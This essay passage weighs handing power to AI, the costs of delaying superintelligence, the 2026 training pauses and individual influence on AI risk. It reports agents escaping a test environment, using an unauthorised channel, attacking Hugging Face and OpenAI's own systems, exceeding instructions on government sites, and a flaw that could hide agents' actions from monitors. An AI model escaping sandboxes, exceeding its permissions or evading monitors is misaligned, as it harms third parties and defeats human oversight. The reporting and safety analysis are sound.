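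Alexander also describes a parliament in which each citizen has a personal AI representative. The AI would learn the citizen's views, spend thousands of hours negotiating with the other representatives, and vote as the citizen would if better informed. The citizen could overrule it on any issue. People would have much more say than under an AI president, because they would keep their votes and get help using them.

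A vote also loses value if the electorate can grow without limit. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a digital mind with the right to vote could copy itself many times before an election. A democracy could deny such minds the vote, restrict copying, or let power go to whoever could afford the most copies. They also mention making the original share its vote with its copies, which would remove the incentive to make copies for extra votes.

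The strongest of Alexander's five proposals is to build a godlike AI, make sure it is fully aligned and let it arrange the world as it sees fit. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks he prefers this one. She asks how anyone could be sure of the AI's benevolence, and at what point most of humanity would consent to its rule. She also describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying.

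Handover could also happen without anyone proposing it, through the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views and not the company's, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Ball accepts that people could still benefit greatly if the machines valued them, but he does not consider this a positive vision.

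### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about these ideas. Axios reported on the 25th, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources said some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

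Amodei denied holding this view. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have long defended autocracy by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions, but that even if it did, this would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

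Other evidence is mixed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejects handover, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026) reports that Amodei said in February he would want AI to handle some matters of life and safety, and that he predicted in 2024 that AI systems would become leaders who give humans instructions. Neither remark contradicts his post, since the first could be about particular tasks and the second is a forecast.

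The claims about Anthropic's staff come mainly from people Axios did not name. Amodei can speak for his own views but cannot rule out that his employees hold others. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this figure does not come from a survey. The companies also have commercial reasons to join the argument. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and its rivals gain if customers and politicians see them as the defenders of human control.

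Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said he hoped people would still decide their own future. unwire.hk reports that he thought it would be hard to persuade anyone to accept a cure for cancer if it meant losing all autonomy and control. Wang also clearly opposes handing society over to AI. In these statements, neither Altman nor Wang explains how people would keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

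Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has a more specific plan, which Mowshowitz summarises. Companies would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor other systems and stay ahead of any that went wrong, so that no misaligned system became powerful enough to endanger the world. The plan would require a cap on the pace of AI progress. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce the cap.

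Amodei's position depends on separating government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He welcomes much of this automation but might limit AI systems' role in building their successors, and would consider slowing some deployments to protect jobs. Ball's imaginary company shows why the separation may not hold. Each of its decisions is an ordinary business task, but if enough companies automate such tasks, people lose control of the economy even though no law transferred it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that gave machines a larger role.

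It is also unclear which humans would be in charge. When CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He suggested some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he expected to take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody has voted on this. Joint oversight would also give no say to people whose governments are not elected.

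### Leaving superintelligence unbuilt

Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of is either a form of handover or at least as likely to end badly. This is too strong if an arrangement such as the parliament of AI representatives could last, since people would keep the power to overrule it. But nobody has shown how to make any of these arrangements last for centuries, so he is right that their supporters have the harder case to make.

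Not building superintelligence leaves people with what they have now. A Norwegian would keep her vote, her pension and a good chance of reaching 85, while a North Korean would still live under a dictatorship. Neither would face the dangers of superintelligence, but both would grow old and die unless ordinary medicine prevented it.

To enforce a ban, governments would have to detect secret projects in other countries, and Bostrom and colleagues note that suppressing a dangerous technology might require intensive global surveillance. Such surveillance could take away some of the control over people's own lives that the ban was supposed to protect. If the ban covered only superintelligence, companies and governments could still legally replace office workers and soldiers with less capable systems, so people might lose their say anyway.

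## What waiting costs and what it buys

A ban or a pause lets people keep what they have now, but about 170,000 people continue to die each day. Whether a delay is justified depends on how many of these deaths superintelligence could prevent and how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Statistics on deaths are fairly good, but nobody has measured the pace of safety work.

### Which deaths superintelligence could prevent

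Roughly three-quarters of deaths worldwide come from heart disease, cancer and other non-infectious diseases, mostly in later life. Nearly five million children under five die each year, many from pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or birth complications.

Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. About 5.7 million people would then die each year instead of 62 million, so superintelligence would prevent about nine deaths in ten. Most deaths among 20-year-olds have external causes, such as accidents. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence could reduce these deaths too.

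Inventing a treatment does not guarantee that people get it. Doctors already know how to treat most of the infections that kill small children. Effective HIV drugs appeared in the 1990s, yet AIDS still kills hundreds of thousands of people every year. A superintelligent economy might make medicine cheap enough for everyone to afford, but someone would still have to deliver it.

### How soon the medicine could arrive

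In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made the optimistic prediction that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years. He pointed out that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Amodei, whose company sells AI, started out as a biologist. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field of AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research.

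Sceptics can reply that much of the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from saving infants and young adults. Extending the lives of the very old has been much harder, and nobody has beaten the record of 122 years set by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. An 85-year-old cured of cancer may soon die of heart disease or dementia, so very long lives would require slowing or reversing ageing itself. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that a drug can make people live longer by slowing ageing.

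Clinical trials also take time, though a powerful drug would need less. Suppose researchers give a drug to 5,000 people in their seventies and a placebo to another 5,000, and that 2 per cent of such people normally die each year. If the drug halves the death rate, about 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second will die within a year, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If it cuts the death rate by only a twentieth, about 95 and 100 will die, and researchers would need well over a hundred times as many people to get an equally clear result. But a one-year trial could not show whether the powerful drug causes cancer after twenty years. That risk would give a healthy 20-year-old good reason to wait, though someone who is dying might take the drug anyway.

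If medical treatment arrives years after superintelligence is launched, the lag mostly changes which people a delayed launch harms and does little to weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose the launch is in 2035 and the treatment reaches everyone in 2045. Postponing the launch by a year postpones the treatment to 2046, which is too late for people who die in 2045. People who die in 2035 would miss the treatment with or without the postponement. Barnett's figure of 680 million deaths for a ten-year pause therefore covers the wrong people, though the total may be roughly right if the treatment eventually reaches everyone.

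A long wait for treatment after launch can favour launching earlier. With the rising death rates used earlier and risk falling by a tenth each year, the best delay is about seven years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 13 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If treatment arrives ten years after launch, these delays fall to about four and 11 years. People now alive will be older by then and dying at a higher rate, so each year of delay leads to more deaths among them. Bostrom did not produce these figures, which come from an extension of his model.

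A long wait for treatment would be hardest on the old. If a treatment arrived ten years after launch, an 80-year-old who can expect to live another eight years would have less than a one-in-three chance of still being alive.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would reduce the number of deaths during a delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, with no more deaths in that time than would occur in under ten years at the current rate.

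A treatment far weaker than the one Bostrom expects from superintelligence would also justify waiting longer, which would bring a large gain in safety. If a treatment halved death rates starting today, the best delay in the example above would rise from seven years to between 11 and 12, or from 13 years to about 18 if the risk started at 50 per cent.

AI systems short of superintelligence might help find such a treatment, but Bostrom doubts they would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines have to pass trials and then reach billions of people. He considers a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is several decades away. Governments that want to slow AI could also fund research on ageing, which would benefit the people most likely to die during the delay.

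Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, would also reduce how much people lose by dying before the launch. A woman with a one-in-five chance of revival would lose four-fifths as much. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. Many people might not want to wake up decades later among strangers. Revival would also probably need the technology that a successful launch would bring, so a catastrophe that killed everyone else would also end the frozen woman's chance of revival.

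### How fast safety work lowers the risk

The rates of safety progress in Bostrom's models are all assumptions. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a rough guess instead. He puts the risk from a superintelligence launched at that time at 50 per cent and thinks each year of research might lower it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expects the easiest discoveries to come first, which would slow progress over time. He also expects more researchers to join the field and their experiments to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, which would speed it up. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, but calls his estimates very uncertain.

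On McAleese's figures, the best launch date depends heavily on the death rate. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point. At Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, deaths during that year lower the share of people who survive by 1.25 points, so launching at once is best. At the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, they lower it by less than 0.4 points. With death rates that rise as people age, waiting would be worthwhile for about 14 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 36 per cent.

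A delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might prevent. McAleese puts the chance that a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, destroys humanity's future at about one in 10,000 per century. This is one ten-thousandth of a percentage point a year, far too little to outweigh the gain he expects from safety research. He takes dangers from future technologies, such as engineered diseases, much more seriously.

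Recent evidence on safety progress is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten chosen failures. If AI can do safety research, progress could be much faster than McAleese expected. But researchers can choose only failures they already know about, and the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has noticed.

Companies look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In September OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, was harder to monitor. It also warned that safety may not keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

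The two findings are not directly comparable, because safety work can make a given model less dangerous while the next model is more dangerous. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, but more capable models raise it by 15 per cent. The risk then grows by 3.5 per cent a year (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). Waiting makes the launch safer only if safety work cuts the risk faster than new capabilities raise it, which is much easier if companies stop building more capable models.

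### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and their pauses give some idea of what companies can do with extra time.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents broke into Hugging Face | A research model reached the internet | No incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
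| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Main work done | Securing research systems and extending monitoring | Attacking its own defences and repairing them | Improving security and alignment |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research systems.

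Another reason for the summer pause was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). On 18 August OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and test safeguards.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked this pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Some had found digital keys to data at the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. OpenAI later said a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*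 (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its 11-day September pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the repairs also protected people outside OpenAI.

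Eleven days were therefore enough to find and fix serious security problems. These repairs make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't change what it would try to do if it escaped. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the results. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions hidden from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

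Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January 2027. The company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

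Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter sceptical of the delay, reports that Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining begins. But it accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

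When one company paused, its rivals kept working in each case where their activity is known. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models before Anthropic delayed its own. A pause by one company may therefore delay superintelligence by much less than the length of the pause, or not at all if a rival gets there first. Fewer people would then die waiting for superintelligence, but the safety gain would also be smaller.

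If Anthropic's delay did postpone superintelligence by six weeks, about seven million people would die in that time, or less than a tenth of 1 per cent of everyone alive. On a simple count of expected survivors, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. Six weeks of work by more than a hundred people might plausibly lower the risk by that much, but no existing test could detect such a small change.

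### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. If governments pause too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Badly written rules may keep companies busy with paperwork while the real dangers remain. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore the next warning. A campaign for a pause could also lead companies to unite in their own defense and sideline safety researchers.

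The world could also face a larger jump when the pause ends. Suppose that during a two-year ban on large training runs, better chips and algorithms together make training three times as effective each year. The first run after the ban would be nine times as effective as the last one before it, and people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. A ban that also covered research on algorithms would reduce this danger, but it would be harder to enforce.

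A short pause could become indefinite without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge of the launch may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then their replacements may prefer to wait for the same reason.

Reducing some of these dangers can increase others. A weak agreement lets work continue in secret or in countries that refuse to join. A strong one prevents this, but it requires close surveillance and could become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the length of his list is not evidence that pauses usually fail. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research.

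How likely each danger is depends on who imposes the pause. A company in the lead can use some or all of its lead for safety work. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this on their own, though neither had a long lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader could therefore pause for a year at most, and probably much less.

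A government moratorium could last longer than a pause that relies on one company's lead, and it would bind every company in the country. But an exemption for national security might move the work into military projects with less public oversight. An international ban could cover military projects too if inspectors had enough access. Bostrom worries that a ban enforced everywhere could become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work. He suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This would allow a longer delay than a company's lead does, without needing a permanent enforcement agency.

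The 2026 pauses are too short and too small to test most of these dangers. They do show that a company can stop and start again within weeks, so a pause by one company doesn't have to become permanent. After its second pause, OpenAI said it expected to need more pauses.

### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for an extra year or two. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In terms of the timing models, he is betting that safety work can lower the risk quickly. About 1.5 per cent of everyone alive would die during a two-year delay, so lowering the risk by about 1.5 percentage points would be enough to make the delay worthwhile.

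His November sequel proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new leading model before training it and again before using or releasing it, and independent testers would have to audit it. Outside evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. Regulators could block models that did not meet safety standards suited to their capabilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

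Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, 14-day waits would take 26 generations of models to add up to a year, and 90-day waits would take about four. A 90-day wait required by law could therefore provide a year or two within a few generations, while the voluntary 14-day wait mainly gives researchers a chance to study each model before it helps build another.

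Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. He proposes a coalition of powerful countries that would ban it at home and use their control over advanced chips to stop others from building it. Other kinds of AI development could continue under his proposal.

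Miotti overstates the case, because even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a two-year delay would give most people alive today two more years of life. If safety research has some chance of succeeding, the delay also raises that chance. But he is right that extra time does not guarantee a safe launch. If researchers have not solved the safety problem after two years, a company that treats the date as a deadline will launch anyway. Amodei's proposal would protect people only if regulators were able and willing to refuse permission for as long as necessary.

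In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz objects that companies cannot slow a race they are also speeding up. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. If he is right, some of the extra time Amodei wants would only replace time that Anthropic's own work had taken away.

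### Measurements that would change the best date

The table applies the rising death rates used earlier to different rates of safety progress. The delays are approximate and are not Bostrom's.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 5 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 13 years |
| 20% | 6½ years | 10 years |
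| 50% | 4 years | 5 years |

Measuring safety progress would help most if the rate turned out to be very low. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best choice is to launch now if progress is 1 per cent a year, but to wait seven years if it is 10 per cent. Raising the rate from 10 to 20 per cent hardly changes the launch date, though it more than halves the risk at launch.

One way to measure progress would be to keep a model's capabilities fixed while one team plants hidden faults in it, such as a secret aim or a tendency to deceive its users, and a second team tries to find them. If the second team missed 40 per cent of the faults one year and 30 per cent of equally difficult ones the next, the share it missed would have fallen by a quarter. This would give better evidence than a guess, particularly if an independent organisation ran the test, but it would not measure the risk of extinction,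 because a superintelligence might hide its faults better than people can.

Companies would also need to measure how much capabilities grew over the same period. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree to cap capabilities until they can monitor their models better. Exame reports that one measure he suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He accepts that no single measure is enough, because companies use different data and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

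Better evidence about ageing could matter almost as much. A trial showing that an existing drug halved deaths among people in their seventies would justify several more years of safety work. More precise forecasts of how quickly superintelligence could deliver treatments would change the date less, since even a ten-year wait for treatment moved it by only two or three years.

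## How much one person can affect the transition

Better measurements would help someone who could choose the launch date, but no single person can. A person who favours a particular date still has to ask how much she can influence the actual one, and whether the effort is worthwhile for her own sake or only for other people's.

### One in a million

If 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, each person's average share of the reduction is one in a million. For one researcher, this is like removing a one-in-a-million risk of her own death. If she has 40 years left, she gains about 21 minutes of life on average. If a successful launch would give her 1,400 years, she gains about 12 hours. US government agencies generally value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, which makes the change worth about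 $10 to her, too little to be a reason for choosing a career.

Across 8.2 billion people, the same change saves about 8,200 lives in expectation. She will almost certainly save nobody, because the launch will probably turn out the same with or without her work. The 8,200 comes from a tiny chance that her work saves everyone.

A risk that someone would ignore in their own life may still be too large to impose on the world. In The Intrinsic Perspective (2026), Erik Hoel recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been higher than three in a million. This limit is only three times the average researcher's share in this example.

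### Joining a field that already exists

The average share probably overstates what someone deciding whether to join the field would add, because earlier members have probably taken the most promising projects. Suppose each doubling of the workforce cuts risk by the same further amount. The total reduction then grows with the logarithm of the number of people *n*, and the last person to join contributes 1 / ln *n* of the average. With 10,000 people, that is about a ninth, or 890 expected lives instead of 8,200.

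She might also be replaceable, because her employer will usually hire someone else if she turns down a job. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the next applicant would have done the work equally well, her contribution falls to about 270 lives. The full effect depends on what that applicant does if she takes the job. He might do useful safety work elsewhere, which would restore part of her contribution, or he might join a company racing to build more capable models.

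The last person to join an effort sometimes contributes more than the average member. A campaign that is one vote short of a majority gains far more from its next supporter than from any of the previous hundred, and a team of good programmers may achieve little until it finds someone who can design experiments.

### Estimates of a safety career

The 2023 forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the impact of a career in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns. In this model, when the field had 350 people, one more career averted 49 microdooms, a sixth of the average of about 290.

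Another model assumes that a tenth of the people produce nine-tenths of the results. Each person then averts 286 microdooms on average, but the median person averts only 31. A third model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by ten percentage points at a steady rate, which gives 10 microdooms per career. The post concludes that one more career averts at least one microdoom, equivalent to saving about 8,000 people alive today. But the reductions of 10 and 20 percentage points are assumptions, and they largely determine the answer. Each newcomer also contributes less as the field grows. At 2,000 people, the first model would give about 9 microdooms instead of 49.

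More recent estimates have not narrowed the range. In April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* put the work needed to save one life at between five minutes and a year. The one-year figure assumes that the whole field has a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and that 10,000 researchers share the credit equally, so each contributes one part in 100 million. The five-minute figure assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50 per cent chance of cutting it by five points, so each contributes one part in 100,000. This thousandfold difference in contribution accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates, and no data support either contribution figure.

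In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a university student tried to find a minimum for that value by making sceptical assumptions, including a 0.75 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 70 per cent chance that someone equally good would take the job anyway. The work still came out as worth about $5 million a year in donations to effective global health charities. In a May 2026 correction, the student admitted wrongly attributing the 0.75 per cent to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25 per cent. The student warns that other numbers are probably wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

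Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such calculations literally. When most inputs are guesses, he would weigh the result against what good charities usually achieve, which greatly lowers extreme estimates.

*How much does work in AI safety help the world* suggests another check, which is to compare a career's effect with an equal share of influence, or one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future. A one-in-a-million effect is 10,000 times that share, so a new graduate who expects to have one would need to explain why she has so much more influence than other people. The small size of the field is a good part of the explanation, but the advantage shrinks as more people join.

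### Moving the date

At 170,000 deaths a day, about two people die every second. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, bringing a successful launch forward by one second would save nearly two lives, but it would also remove a second of safety work. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a second of work lowers it by about 0.7 in a billion, which saves between five and six lives in expectation. Under those assumptions, delaying launch by a second does more good than harm. If the risk is only 5 per cent, a second of work saves about 1.4 lives in expectation, and launching a second earlier is slightly better.

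An engineer at a leading AI company can make the same comparison. If she contributes a thousandth of its progress and would take four weeks to replace, her resignation would delay the company by about 40 minutes. If that delayed the launch by 40 minutes too, about 4,800 more people would die waiting for it. The extra safety work would save about 13,000 expected lives if the risk is 20 per cent, but only 3,300 if it is 5 per cent. She cannot tell whether resigning would do good or harm unless she knows roughly how high the risk is and how fast it is falling.

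People who work on safety face a similar doubt. A commenter on the April 2026 estimate suggested that much safety research mainly makes products easier to release. The estimate's author agreed that some people's work probably does harm overall, but noted that everyone disagrees about whose work that is. If a researcher has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected effect is a fifth of what it would be if she were certain to lower it.

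Warnings about AI can also backfire. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) quotes a speaker who raises the possibility that well-meant efforts to publicise the danger of AI sped up its development, partly by encouraging people to found DeepMind and OpenAI. The speaker did not claim to know whether this was true.

### The decisive vote

Voters also have a tiny chance of changing something important. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan explain why voting can make sense for someone who cares about other people. In a close election, the chance that one vote decides the result falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people the result affects rises with the size of the country. These effects roughly cancel out, so a vote's expected benefit to everyone combined is about the same in a larger country,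 while its expected benefit to the voter alone is smaller.

For example, suppose a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 340 million Americans by $100. Her vote is worth $3,400 to the country on average, but only a thousandth of a cent to her. An hour at the polling station is therefore a good use of her time if she votes for everyone's benefit, but not if she votes only for her own $100.

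The same reasoning applies to a researcher who lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Even if she gives each stranger's life a thousandth of the weight she gives her own, the change is worth about eight times her own life to her. If she gives each a millionth, it is worth less than a hundredth of her life, and she would probably prefer to do something else.

Unlike a voter, who knows which candidate her vote helps, a safety researcher may be wrong about whether her work helps or does harm. She may also never find out, whereas officials count votes. And she commits years to the work instead of an hour.

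### Who has more influence

The next table uses invented inputs to compare people in different positions.

| Person | Assumption | Fall in catastrophe probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a leading AI company | 5% chance of changing the whole industry's practice, which cuts the risk by one point | 500 in a million | 4.1 million |
| US senator | 5% chance of casting the deciding vote for a law that cuts the risk by half a point | 250 in a million | 2 million |
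| Safety researcher | Last of 10,000 to join, 70% replaceable | 0.03 in a million | 270 |
| Donor of $1 million | Pays five extra researchers for one year of a 20-year career | 0.03 in a million | 220 |
| Voter | One-in-10-million chance of deciding an election that cuts the risk by half a point | 0.0005 in a million | 4 |

Only the company head and the senator change the odds enough to matter for their own survival. A reduction in risk of 500 in a million is nearly as large as a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death. A researcher, donor or voter has to act mainly for other people's sake.

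Company heads have shown some of this influence in 2026. Two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers had backed his call to slow down, though policymakers' reactions were mixed. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest that the essay began a new phase in the debate. However, backing the essay is easier than slowing down, which a company head has to justify to investors.

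A senator has a good chance of deciding a vote only when it is close. After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republican senators could get it through the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 11 of them and about 40 House Republicans. The fourth Republican senator to agree would therefore matter much more than the eighth, unless the eighth would bring along three others.

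Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, could win 70 or more votes in the Senate. A single senator is less likely to decide whether such a law passes, but she could still have a large effect by drafting it well or getting it on the agenda.

Tens of millions of people vote in congressional elections, so each voter gets little of the credit for changing Congress. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against Republicans, which would mean that most of those votes were about something else. Hoel nevertheless wants voters and their representatives to take control from AI companies immediately. He says he hesitated for years, partly because he doubted that AI would keep improving. Voters can also write to their representatives. A representative who receives fifty thoughtful letters about a neglected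 bill may pay attention to it, and fifty letters are far easier to collect than enough votes to decide an election.

Large donors can pay for work that nobody else would fund. Estimates of what they achieve vary as widely as those for careers. A commenter on the microdooms post cited a paper that put the cost of saving one life through AI safety at between $16 and $12,000. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, and the evidence for that estimate is much better. A donor who distrusts the AI figures can reasonably prefer to fund malaria nets.

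### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to.

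Jacob Coxon was probably easy to replace as a researcher. In Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*, a former colleague calls him a "normal researcher". He had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work at Anthropic, but felt that this too would make him "complicit in the race". He had far more influence by leaving publicly than he was likely to have had by staying, because hardly anyone outside the company would have heard his concerns if he had stayed.

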